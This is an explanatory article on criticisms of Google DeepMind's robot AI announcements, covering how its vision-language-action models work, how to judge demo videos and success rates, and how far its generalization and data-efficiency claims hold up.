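# Criticisms of Google DeepMind's robotics claims: demo videos, generalization and evaluation

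## What Google DeepMind has claimed about its robots

Since July 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, has announced a series of AI models that control robots, from RT-2 to Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Most of the robots come from other companies, such as Apptronik, a Texas maker of humanoids, and Franka, whose arms many academic labs use. The announcements usually combine demo videos (public clips of a robot doing a task) with a few headline numbers and broad statements about what the robots can do without practice. Critics dispute how much these announcements prove.

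### How the models control a robot

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Chebotar and Yu (2023), in *RT-2*, explained how Google DeepMind built an early one. The team started from a vision-language model, which had already learned from web data to caption pictures, recognise objects and answer questions about images. Such a model produces its answers as tokens, which are short units of text, and the team wrote robot movements as tokens too. Each movement is a string of eight numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number signals whether to continue or stop, the next three shift the gripper, three more rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. The team then trained the model further on a mixture of web data and robot recordings, so that it learned to produce movement strings the same way it produced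 sentences.

The model runs in a loop. It receives the current camera image and an instruction such as "put the strawberry into the correct bowl", then outputs a string of numbers. The robot moves a little, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats until the model sets the stop flag. No one has to write a program for strawberries, because the model has learned from web data what a strawberry looks like and from robot recordings how to reach and grip. This gives some reason to expect that a VLA will cope with an object no robot in its data ever touched, but much less reason to expect it to produce a motion no robot in its data ever made.

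Each recorded attempt at a task is a training example (papers also use "demonstration" or "episode"). A person usually produces it by teleoperation, controlling the robot from a distance. Employees at Mercedes-Benz, for instance, used teleoperation and augmented reality to pass their knowledge of the production line to Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, according to Assembly Magazine's *Mercedes-Benz Deploys Humanoids at Berlin Assembly Plant*. Collecting examples is slow. The examples used for RT-2 took 13 robots 17 months to collect in an office kitchen. For Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind combined teleoperation with video examples and simulation, as Will Knight reported in WIRED in July 2026.

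A person can also teleoperate a robot during the performance, and the two uses are easily confused. Knight described the robots in the July 2026 videos as working autonomously, with no human steering. This does not rule out many hours of human steering beforehand.

An embodied reasoning (ER) model plans, tracks progress and calls a VLA or other tools, but does not itself produce motor commands. The model card for a recent version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as the model's only output. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (2025), Carolina Parada, the laboratory's head of robotics, gave the hypothetical example of a robot that has to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash according to local rules. The ER model looks up the rules on the internet, works out from the camera images where each object belongs, and passes the VLA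 one plain-language instruction at a time, which the VLA turns into movement.

The ER model also has to judge whether a step worked, which Graesser and Xu (2026) call success detection in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. This judgment determines whether the system retries a failed step or moves on. It is hard because the robot's own arm may block the view, and the model has to combine images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera.

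The two models' roles now overlap a little, because since version 1.5 the VLA can also write out its reasoning before it moves. Told to sort laundry by colour, it first writes that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else in the black one, then that the red sweater comes next, then how to bring the sweater within easier reach. Still, a robot that looks up the right recycling rule and then drops the can has planned correctly but moved badly, and someone told only that "the robot" failed or succeeded cannot tell which model was responsible.

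An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its arms, hands and sensors. A movement string for a single gripper won't work on a humanoid with two five-fingered hands, so a model needs either examples from each body or a way to transfer skills between bodies. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, wrote that her team had trained its model mainly on data from ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, and had also run it on Franka arms and specialised it for Apollo. Adapting to a new body has since become easier. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, wrote that it takes a few hours for a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

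### The releases in order

The series includes VLAs and ER models with similar names, so it is easy to attribute a claim to the wrong model. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) named dexterity, reliability and safety as the areas in which the newest release improved. The table's figures for that release come from *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a summary of the company's post by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

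| Date | Release | Robots | Main claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | RT-2 (VLA) | One-armed robots with a gripper | Success in previously unseen scenarios rose to 62%, from 32% for its predecessor RT-1. | Chebotar and Yu |
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics (VLA), with the first ER model | ALOHA 2, Franka arms, Apollo | The VLA solves tasks absent from its training and more than doubles the performance of other VLAs on a generalization benchmark. | Parada |
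| June 2025 | Gemini Robotics On-Device (VLA) | ALOHA, Franka arms, Apollo | The model runs on the robot itself, without a network connection. | Google DeepMind |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 (VLA) and ER 1.5 | ALOHA 2, Franka arms, Apollo | Motions learned on one robot body work on another. | Parada |
| April 2026 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 (ER) | Boston Dynamics' Spot | The model reads gauges and detects from several camera views when a task is complete. | Graesser and Xu |
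| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 (VLA), ER 2 and On-Device 2 | Apollo 2, Franka Duo and others | One model controls an entire humanoid, "from feet to fingertips". | Parada |
| November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 (VLA) | Apollo 2 and others | Success rates on more than 200 real-world tasks are 30% to 100% above an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. | 凤凰网 |

Generalization means success under conditions that differ from the training data, such as new objects, scenes, wordings or motions. Google DeepMind's claims have centred on it from the start, but the conditions they cover have expanded. In 2023 they were mostly new objects, backgrounds and commands. By September 2025 they also included new robot bodies. The November 2026 announcement added a factory trial, in which Apollo 2 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a reported success rate of 96%.

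Developers can use the recent ER models through Google's own services, while the VLAs go to selected partners. Google also gives early access to models that are not public to outside organisations it calls trusted testers. Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025) reported that the first group of testers included the robot makers Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics.

### The strongest wording

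Parada made the boldest claim of March 2025, writing that Gemini Robotics could handle many kinds of task without extra preparation, even "tasks it has never seen before in training". Some of the confidence behind this claim came from informal trials. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes how Parada's team gathered around an ALOHA robot before the announcement and asked it to do tasks it had not done, with objects it had not seen. The account of that session begins with "We did random things".

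Google DeepMind repeated the claim in 2026, writing on its *Gemini Robotics 2* product page that the model completes a variety of tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before". Knight, covering the same release in WIRED, wrote that AI models cannot yet perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. Both could be true, because some new tasks are much more demanding than others. Tying a knot for the first time is harder than putting an unfamiliar toy into a familiar box. The product page's wording covers both kinds of task, so a reader has to find out which kind the laboratory tested.

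The phrase "any robot" is similarly loose. Google DeepMind claims on its current product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that the model can control "any type of robot, from tabletop robots to full humanoids". The July 2026 figures for adapting the model to a new body are a few hours and up to a couple of hundred examples. These are impressive by the standards of the field, but they mean that someone has to adapt the model to the robot first. They are also specifically for two-armed robots and the On-Device model.

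The wording on dexterity changed faster than any other. In July 2026 Parada described human-level dexterity as something her team was still working towards, and she conceded that the robots still needed to move faster. Less than four months later, Google DeepMind said on the product page for its November model that the model "unlocks human-level dexterity" with hands that have 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The model may have improved that much, but to establish this, one would want to time people and robots doing the same tasks with the same objects.

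Parada has also linked the models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people across the whole range of tasks. She called Gemini Robotics 1.5 a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world", and used nearly the same phrase for Gemini Robotics 2 ten months later. In her interview with WIRED, she described "what we call like physical AGI" as getting "a robot to do anything that a human can". She did not say in the interview that the robots were close to this. A reader can set these statements aside when weighing what a particular model does, because they describe a goal, and no experiment on a present-day robot could show that a release was not a milestone towards it.

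Google DeepMind's overview page for the model family, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes robots that "autonomously solve a range of complex tasks". In the ordinary sense, "autonomously" means that no hidden operator controls the robot during the task, a claim that can be checked. The word does not specify how many training examples the task required, how often the robot failed, or whether a person tidied the table between attempts.

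### Success rates and progress scores

A trial is one scored attempt by a robot at a task. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. A progress score gives partial credit for the steps the robot completed.

Suppose a robot has to pack a lunchbox in four steps: put in a sandwich, put in an apple, put in a napkin, and close the lid. In ten trials, it completes all four steps four times, and six times it packs the three items but fails to close the lid. Its success rate is 40%. If each step earns a quarter of a point, its average progress score for the same trials is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.75)/10, or 85%. Researchers have good reason to use progress scores, since they distinguish a robot that almost completes the task from one that fails at the first step. But the success rate is more relevant to someone who needs the whole task done.

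A relative improvement doesn't show the starting point. The 100% rise at the top of the range that 凤凰网 reported is almost certainly relative, so it could describe a robot that went from 10% to 20% or one that went from 45% to 90%. The March 2025 claim of "more than doubles" also leaves out the starting point. RT-2's results are easier to interpret because both rates are given. It nearly doubled the older model's success rate in unseen cases, from 32% to 62%, but still failed in more than a third of them.

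Some published "success rates" come from tests in which no robot moves. Graesser and Xu use the label for tests of an ER model on images, including one on reading instruments, where ER 1.6 reached 93% using a technique that zooms in on the picture and runs code to measure it. This ability is useful for a robot that inspects a plant, but the test measures only whether the model reads the gauge correctly, not whether a robot can reach it. The November 2026 announcement also reported 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get around a robot's safety limits. That result is for Gemini 4 Argon, a separate Google model, and doesn't measure how well Gemini Robotics 2.5 handles objects.

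### The main complaints

Critics object that Google DeepMind selects the videos it publishes, so viewers cannot see how often a robot failed at the same task. They consider the tests of generalization too narrow to support claims about homes and workplaces. They point out that the skills shown depend on large amounts of teleoperation data, and that each new kind of task may require collecting such data again. They also complain that outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

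## How to judge a robot demo video

When Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists and engineers, covered Google DeepMind's March 2025 robots, it asked "just how cherry-picked are these examples in the slick video?" One reader replied that companies obviously use their best takes in advertisements. Another suspected "single miracle takes" of scenes that might be completely scripted. A third wrote that the Gemini team had admitted to faking demos, probably thinking of a Google video from December 2023. That video, which involved no robots, appeared to show the Gemini model holding a spoken conversation about live footage of a person drawing and moving objects, but Google had given the model still images and written prompts.

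None of these readers offered evidence that Google DeepMind had faked a robot clip. But a genuine clip can still mislead viewers about how well the robot works. To judge one, it helps to ask whether a person was steering the robot, whether the footage runs at normal speed, whether it is one continuous take, how many takes the crew filmed, who chose the task and the objects, and whether the team had trained the model for that task.

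### Steering and speed

Lawrence Bonk, in Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, described himself as "fairly skeptical of this stuff" but noted that Google promised "real-time footage" of "fully autonomous" robots in its July 2026 video. He contrasted this with Tesla's Optimus humanoids, which human operators had controlled in a high-profile demo. Google's labels are useful because, unlike a word such as "versatile", they are specific enough to be proven false. If an operator had been steering the robots, Google would have been lying.

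A teleoperated clip is evidence that the robot's motors and hands can do the task, but it doesn't show whether the software can. In *Gemini Robotics 2: what DeepMind's own numbers show*, Alicia Kirana Utomo (2026) quoted a Reddit commenter who noted that robots move much faster when people pilot them and concluded that software is the bottleneck. Utomo also reported Google DeepMind's own measurements, which support that conclusion. The planning model ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a human teleoperator, but 60.0% when it directed a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a real robot. Because the planner was the same, much of the 14-point gap probably comes from the VLA's weaker execution. An autonomous clip is therefore useful because it tests the software, which is probably the weaker part of the system.

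Playback speed is easier to check if the publisher labels it. At four times normal speed, a two-minute task takes 30 seconds on screen, and a robot that hesitates before every grasp looks fluent. The main July video is labeled "real-time", which rules out speeding up, but the label doesn't cover every clip in the launch. Utomo said a set of clips of the smaller On-Device 2 model showed autonomous tasks "at various speeds", so those clips are a poor guide to how fast the robots work.

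The robots look slow in real time. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described them as pausing to think through moves that a person makes without thinking. Faster motors or chips may not fix this, because speed can change the task itself. A Hacker News commenter, whom Utomo identified as a roboticist, used T-shirts as an example. When the robot folds slowly, the cloth hangs still and the software only has to find the corners and bring them together, which is easy to get right 90% of the time. Folding quickly makes the cloth move too, which makes the problem far harder, so a slow success is weak evidence that the robot could do the same job at a human pace.

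### Cuts and repeated takes

Another Reddit commenter quoted by Utomo asked for "long continuous shots" instead of "sizzle reels with 5 second shots". A cut can hide a dropped object, a long pause, or a person putting something back within the robot's reach.

Long takes are also informative because errors accumulate. Suppose a robot gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish the job only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), but ten short clips, one per step, would look flawless. Parada wrote in July 2026 that the new system can carry out sequences that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. An uncut recording of one such sequence would support that claim much better than a montage.

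Even an uncut clip doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Google DeepMind reported that its robot succeeded 36% of the time at screwing in a light bulb. At that rate, each take fails with probability 0.64. If the takes are independent, the chance of getting at least one good clip in five takes is 1 − 0.64^5, or about 89%. With ten takes, it is about 99%.

Parada's launch post doesn't give the number of takes, so five is only an illustration. Treating the takes as independent is also a simplification. If someone moves the lamp to an easier position after each failure, the chance of a good clip goes up. If the lamp stays in a position the robot can't handle, all five takes may fail for the same reason.

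The same arithmetic shows which kinds of footage would help a viewer tell a weak robot from a strong one. The table compares the robot that succeeds 36% of the time with one that succeeds 92% of the time.

| Result | Chance for the 36% robot | Chance for the 92% robot |
|---|---|---|
| At least one good clip from five takes | 89% | over 99.99% |
| Success on a single take announced in advance | 36% | 92% |
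| Five successes in a row | 0.6% | 66% |

If the crew can try five times, both robots will almost certainly produce a good clip, so the clip is very weak evidence of which robot it shows. Five successes in a row, however, are about 109 times as likely from the better robot. A company with a reliable robot could film such a run in an afternoon, while a company whose robot succeeds 36% of the time would need about 165 attempts at the run, on average.

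A Hackaday reader recommended judging robots by public competitions for this reason, and linked to footage of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Teams got a limited number of attempts, and the audience saw the falls and software crashes. The same reader complained that the robots in company videos never appear anywhere else. Others objected that Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot, already works in many places. They have a point about Spot, but its record doesn't show what a Gemini model can do with a pair of robot arms.

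### Who chose the task, and whether the model had practised it

A Hackaday reader proposed a livestream in which an engineering YouTuber would give the robot prompts on the spot, so that the laboratory could neither pick a convenient task nor discard the failures. In the informal session that Meares described, Parada's own team came up with the new tasks and objects. People who work with a robot every day have a good sense of what it can probably manage, which may influence their choices even when they try to be random.

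The lab also chooses how hard the task is. A Hackaday reader noticed that the robots in the March 2025 video mostly moved one item to one place, and often dropped it in instead of setting it down. Handling an unfamiliar object is less impressive if it can land anywhere in the box.

Some clips contain evidence against scripting. In one that Axios described, a person kept moving a clear bowl while the robot tried to put fruit into it, and the robot kept revising its approach. A robot replaying a fixed sequence of movements would have dropped the fruit where the bowl used to be. The clip is good evidence that the model was responding to its cameras, but it isn't evidence that the robot would do as well with a bowl, a kitchen and a person that Google DeepMind hadn't chosen.

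Axios also described a robot dunking a miniature basketball through a toy hoop, a task for which Google had not trained it. According to the technical report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the model needed fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) for other skills from the same release, such as folding an origami fox and playing a card game. Folding the fox shows more dexterity, but the dunk is better evidence of generalization. A viewer who assumes that the robot also folded the fox without specific training will badly overestimate how well it generalizes.

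Google DeepMind seems to have specifically trained the model for every task shown in the July 2026 video. Bonk wrote that it had, and Knight's account in WIRED agrees, though Bonk quotes from that article, so the two may not be independent. If Bonk is right, the video can't support the claim on Google DeepMind's product page about untrained tasks.

### The success rates behind the July 2026 clips

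Google DeepMind answered part of the criticism by publishing success rates for individual tasks alongside the Gemini Robotics 2 clips. Utomo's transcription of the charts matches the one in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. All eleven results come from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which controlled three combinations of robot and hand.

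| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a bulb | 36% |
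| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Diverse tool kitting | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The video, as Bonk described it, includes a robot screwing in a light bulb and another tying up a garbage bag. According to the table, the success rates for these tasks were 36% and 44%. The product page also lists screwing in a light bulb among the delicate actions the model enables, and Parada's post mentions sealing a ziplock bag, which worked 40% of the time. This doesn't make the clips dishonest, since the robots did these things and Google DeepMind published the rates. But someone who watched the video and skipped the charts couldn't have guessed how often the robots failed.

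The success rate is 92% for unscrewing a bulb but 36% for screwing one in, with the same robot, hand and kind of object. Utomo's explanation is that unscrewing tolerates a sloppy grip, while screwing in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it turns. This seems plausible, and it means that a clip of one task is poor evidence of success at a similar one. An average would also be misleading, because the five tasks with the SharpaWave hand average 48.8%, but 38% without unscrewing.

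Utomo also concluded from the table that the more complicated hand did worse on fine work than the simple gripper. The figures are some evidence for this, but the hand and the gripper did different tasks, so we can't tell how the gripper would have done with a ziplock bag. The five SharpaWave figures are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 trials per task, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

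Google DeepMind acknowledged the weakness in the caption under the charts, which reads "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging". The Next Web paraphrased Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at the laboratory, as saying that true dexterity remains a distant goal and that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. His comments and the table concern the July model. Gemini Robotics 2.5, which followed in November, may do considerably better.

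The launch post also shows On-Device 2 working on robots that were new to it, including the Dexmate and the SO101. Google DeepMind (2026) separately reported that, with the most training data per task, the model succeeded 75.6% of the time on the Dexmate and 53.3% on the SO101, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement in about a year, but the model still failed almost half the time on the SO101.

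One Hacker News commenter quoted by Utomo took the July figure of 36% for screwing in a bulb as a sign that VLAs may not power future robots, a view the commenter attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Another replied that language models had gone from 36% to 100% on many benchmarks within 18 months. The reply is stronger, because a low score on a hard task at one point in time is weak evidence of a permanent limit. The On-Device results also show that success rates on physical tasks can rise quickly. But the last few failures matter most for a robot in someone's kitchen, and the results don't show that these will disappear as quickly as the first ones.

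### Videos without success rates

Utomo quoted a Hacker News commenter who dismissed Google DeepMind's demos as "glorified pick and place with low success rates" and preferred a competitor's openly teleoperated footage. Google DeepMind's defenders can fairly point out that such critics rely on success rates the company itself published.

Utomo, who builds customer-service software and doesn't sell robots, looked for equivalent figures from four other developers. She reported that Figure, a maker of humanoids, showed a four-minute dishwasher run for its Helix 02 model but gave no success percentages. She found none from Tesla or the Chinese robot maker Unitree either. Physical Intelligence, a robotics startup, charted results for individual tasks, but relative to a baseline. She concluded that only Google DeepMind put absolute success rates for each task on its launch page, and warned that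 if companies are criticized for publishing such figures, the next one may publish only videos.

Her survey covers launch materials, so it may leave out rates that developers published in technical papers. The incentive she describes is still real. A viewer who compares Google DeepMind's 36% with a rival's flawless clip is comparing a measured failure rate with an unknown one, and the rival's robot could easily be worse. Figure's four-minute run is better evidence than a five-second clip, but viewers can't calculate a success rate from it without knowing the number of attempts.

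## How to judge a claim that a robot generalizes

To judge a claim of generalization, a reader needs to know what differed from the training data and by how much. Announcements often just use the word "unseen". In *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026) object that this label is vague, because a kitchen with a new layout is a much harder test than a familiar kitchen with a new countertop colour.

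### What changed from the training data

Their own definitions are stricter. Suppose a robot must put a lemon on a plate. The test is in-distribution, meaning it requires no real generalization, if some training example has nearly the same scene and its movements would also solve the test. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table tests visual generalization, because the scene looks different but the old movements still work. Moving the lemon to a spot that no recorded movement would reach tests behavioural generalization.

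In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) distinguish 22 kinds of change to a robot's task. They change one thing about a base task and ask whether this affects what the robot sees, the instruction it receives or the movements it has to make. The table applies their scheme to the changes that come up most often in claims about robots.

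| What changes | Example | What is different for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Background, lighting or irrelevant objects | The same carrot and plate on a table of another colour | Image |
| Wording | "Pick up carrot" instead of "pick up the carrot" | Instruction |
| Position | The carrot lies somewhere else | Image and movement |
| Shape or size | A larger carrot | Image and movement |
| Kind of object | A zucchini instead of a carrot | Image, instruction and movement |
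| Action | "Rotate bottle" instead of "pick bottle" | Instruction and movement |
| Robot body | A new arm or hand | Image and movement |

The table leaves out new rooms because a new room changes several of the listed factors at once, including lighting, clutter and counter height.

Robots handle some changes much more easily than others. In 885 trials with three openly available VLAs, Gao and colleagues found that the models generally coped better with purely visual changes than with changes that called for different movements, though moving the camera was an exception. In *Scaling Generalist Robots*, Google DeepMind researcher Ted Xiao listed backgrounds, lighting and distracting objects as easier, and camera position, table position and the textures of tables and objects as harder. A robot that copes with new lighting may therefore still fail when someone moves the table.

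### RT-2 and the difference between objects and motions

Chebotar, Yu and their colleagues ran about 6,000 trials on RT-2 and several older models. To test generalization, they changed the objects, backgrounds or surroundings. The table compares RT-1 with two versions of RT-2, one built from the vision-language model PaLI-X and the other from PaLM-E.

| Condition | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) |
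|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects, easier | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| New objects, harder | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| New backgrounds, easier | 71% | 96% | 75% |
| New backgrounds, harder | 9% | 48% | 71% |
| New surroundings: kitchen sink | 26% | 63% | 36% |
| New surroundings: office desk | 14% | 35% | 33% |
| Average of the unseen conditions | 32% | 62% | 62% |

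The old and new models did about equally well on tasks from the training data, so RT-2's advantage appeared only under the changed conditions. This suggests that knowledge from the web made the difference, and another experiment supports that explanation. A smaller version of RT-2 trained only on robot data succeeded 9% of the time in unseen conditions, while a model of the same size with web training reached 44%.

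Results varied widely around the 62% average. The only new surroundings were a sink and an office desk, and both versions failed about two-thirds of the time at the desk. The more than 280 tests in unseen conditions also consisted mainly of picking up and placing objects.

Within those limits, RT-2 could follow some surprising instructions. One was "move coke can to taylor swift", which required the robot to carry the can to the right person's picture. On instructions that named celebrities, the PaLI-X version succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 20% for RT-1.

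Captioned photographs on the web can teach a model to recognise Taylor Swift, but a photograph of a towel doesn't contain the arm and gripper movements needed to wipe a table with it. Chebotar and Yu acknowledged that "the robot does not acquire any ability to perform new motions" from the web data. They listed wiping, tool use and folding a towel among the things RT-2 did badly. The claim that RT-2 could do new tasks was therefore accurate only for tasks that reused old motions.

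In the 2024 conference slides *What's Missing for Robotics-First Foundation Models?*, Xiao contrasted "the world" with "1 building", "1 room" and "1 bin". He wrote that the best technology of 2024 was "not sufficient for general robotics" and that the field needed at least one or two paradigm shifts. His criticism is notable because he co-wrote the RT-2 paper and worked at Google DeepMind. The slides predate Gemini Robotics, so they don't show how well later models generalize. The scale is still useful because a test with new objects in the same bin is weak evidence about how a robot will perform in a new building.

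### The March 2025 benchmark

The benchmark behind Parada's "more than doubles" claim has 85 tasks, according to the technical report, *Gemini Robotics*. But the team counted each combination of an instruction and a starting arrangement as a task, so the robot had far fewer than 85 different things to do.

| Category | Share of the benchmark | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 20% | Nothing |
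| Visual | 28% | Extra objects, a cloth over the wooden tabletop, different lighting |
| Instruction | 28% | Typos, Spanish, rephrasing, more detailed descriptions |
| Action | 24% | New positions, or objects of another size, shape or colour |

The visual and instruction tests, which make up 56% of the benchmark, are variations on four tasks in a scene with objects for a lunch bag. The action tests use six tasks across several scenes.

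The "action" tests had the robot reach for things in new places or fold a dress of a different size, but they didn't require a kind of action that was missing from its training. Gao and colleagues found that the same benchmark covered seven of the 22 kinds of change in their taxonomy. The results are decent evidence that the model tolerates ordinary variation in a familiar task, but much weaker evidence for Parada's claim about tasks the model had never seen.

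A smaller experiment in *Gemini Robotics* came closer to testing new tasks. The team ran 100 trials on eight instructions such as "put the Japanese fish delicacy in the lunch-box", for which the robot had to find the sushi among other objects. The ordinary model did reasonably well, and a version with extra training in reasoning about movement did much better. But as in the Taylor Swift example, the hard part was working out which object the instruction meant, because packing a lunch-box was already a familiar task.

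The phrase "out of the box" can also mislead. The team reported that the model succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 dexterous tasks "out of the box", meaning without further training for each task. The team had sampled all 20 tasks from the training dataset, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that they were new.

Outsiders also have to trust the laboratory about what the training data contain. A 2026 paper by Gao and colleagues, two of whom are Google DeepMind staff, partly addresses this with a tool that searches the training data for the examples most similar to a test, then uses a vision-language model to compare them. With the best model, the tool classified 92.5% of pick-and-place tests correctly, but no model exceeded 64.3% on dress folding, where the differences are harder to see.

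They also ran the tool on more than a million ALOHA 2 examples and found that its classifications often matched the laboratory's labels. But in some scenes that the laboratory had labelled in-distribution, the tool detected people in the background and reclassified the test as visual generalization. This mislabelling is minor, and if anything the people made the supposedly easy tests harder. A bigger limitation is that only people with access to the data can use the tool.

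### What "more than doubles" means

The team compared Gemini Robotics with two other models. One was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise. The other was π0, an open VLA from Physical Intelligence. The team wrote its own version of π0 instead of using the published one, and trained it on the same data as Gemini Robotics.

One concern is that the team tuning the rival model, π0, also hoped to beat it. But the team had a good reason to retrain it, because a comparison with the published π0 would have confused the quality of the model with the quality of its data. In the team's internal tests with small amounts of extra training, its version did about as well as the published one on five of eight tasks and better on the other three. If those tests are right, the retrained π0 was a stronger competitor than the published one.

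Training both models on the same data doesn't show which part of the winning model made it win. The team suspected that much of the advantage came from a larger and more powerful vision-language model, combined with diverse data. The result therefore doesn't prove that Google DeepMind has a better method for learning movements.

The doubling is hard to interpret because the main results on the benchmark are progress scores. One task is to put green grapes into the right-hand compartment of a box. The robot gets 0.25 for picking up the grapes without placing them, 0.5 for putting them in the wrong compartment and 1 for putting them in the correct one. A robot that always puts the grapes in the wrong compartment therefore scores twice as high as one that always picks them up but never places them, although neither completes the task.

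Nothing suggests that the actual result was this extreme. The team also charted success rates in an appendix, and Gemini Robotics scored higher there too. But ratios are unhelpful where the other models failed almost completely, as they did with instructions in a new language. In those cases, the team described its own model's performance as "non-zero", a description that even one success would justify.

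### Transfer between robot bodies

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) expanded the benchmark to 230 tasks on three robots (ALOHA, a two-armed Franka and the Apollo humanoid). It added a category for new tasks in new environments, which is closer to what most people mean by generalization. It also tested whether one robot could perform tasks that operators had recorded only on another.

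Apollo's data, for example, contained nothing like opening a wardrobe, so the team took that skill from ALOHA's data. Models trained on one robot's data did poorly on such tests, while a model trained on data from all three robots, with a method the team calls Motion Transfer, did much better. The team reported success rates for these tests as well as progress scores, which matters because progress scores can be generous. On one task in the report, a robot earns 0.9 for trying to hang a belt on a hook, even if it fails.

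This goes further than RT-2, because a robot can perform a motion that is missing from its own data. But the model's data does include the motion, because someone first had to teleoperate another robot through it. The transfer experiments therefore support the claim that a motion is new to the robot, but not that it is new to the model.

The benefit also depended on the robot. ALOHA already had a large dataset and gained little from the other robots' data until the team added Motion Transfer. Apollo had very little data and gained the most from the other robots' data, but Motion Transfer added less. Google DeepMind suggested that the method may work less well when the robots' bodies are very different. That would be a real limitation, because borrowed data would be most valuable for humanoids. The evidence on this point is thin, since the test of transfer from ALOHA to Apollo had only seven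 tasks.

The team also found that version 1.5 did far better than the older On-Device model on Franka and Apollo, but acknowledged that this wasn't an "apples-to-apples comparison" because the older model was trained on less data. The team's more careful experiments kept the model the same and changed only the data and the training method, so they are better evidence that transfer works.

### How much human work a new skill needs

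According to Xiao, 17 months of data collection for RT-2 produced about 130,000 training examples. For the first Gemini Robotics model, operators spent 12 months recording thousands of hours on a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots. By 2026, the ALOHA 2 dataset that Gao and colleagues searched was roughly eight times the size of RT-2's.

Critics argue that this is too expensive to repeat for every task people might want a robot to do. Google DeepMind's researchers partly agree. In *Gemini Robotics*, a 2025 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan called data "definitely a blocker" because collecting it requires physical robots. Xiao called real robot data "rare and expensive" in his slides, but added that the problem might not be intractable.

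The model needed between 2,000 and 5,000 additional examples of each task to fold an origami fox or pack a lunch-box, two of the most impressive skills of March 2025. The robot takes more than two minutes to pack the lunch-box. If a human operator also takes two minutes, collecting that many examples would require about 67 to 167 hours of teleoperation, not counting failed attempts and time spent resetting the table.

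After this training, the robot packed the lunch-box in all 20 trials, and the six specialised skills averaged a 79% success rate. These are strong results for dexterity but poor evidence of generalization, because the team mostly tested the robot under the conditions it had trained for.

Google DeepMind replies that broad training makes each new skill easier to teach, and its best evidence comes from the same experiment. A model trained on the specialised examples without the general robot training succeeded 0% of the time on every task. The thousands of specialised examples were useful only in combination with the much larger dataset.

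Shorter tasks need fewer examples. With at most 100, which take between 15 minutes and an hour to record, the model exceeded 70% success on seven of eight tasks. These were parts of the longer skills, such as drawing a card or making the first fold of the fox. The comparison helps in judging claims about learning from few examples, because a hundred may be enough for one fold, but the team used thousands for the whole fox.

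Gopalakrishnan said on the podcast that a task needs more data if it is harder or if the robot has to do it in a wider range of situations. Xiao estimated that adapting to a simple pick-and-place task might take 10 to 100 examples, while screwing in something small might take thousands or even tens of thousands. He expected these numbers to fall. He was less confident than Gopalakrishnan that the approach would scale to a humanoid that walks, bends and handles objects across hundreds of tasks.

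Parada's figure of fewer than 200 examples for a new two-armed robot suggests that the number of examples needed is falling. But a model adapted to a new robot may still be unreliable on it, as On-Device 2's failures on the SO101 show. To judge whether a low number of examples is impressive, readers also need to know how difficult the task was, how much the conditions varied and how often the robot succeeded.

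Another objection is that the recordings leave out touch, which cheaper data collection wouldn't change. Gao and colleagues wrote that the 2025 On-Device model received four camera views, the robot's joint positions and an instruction. A person screwing in a light bulb can feel the thread catch, but a model with these inputs has to infer it from the camera images and how the joints move.

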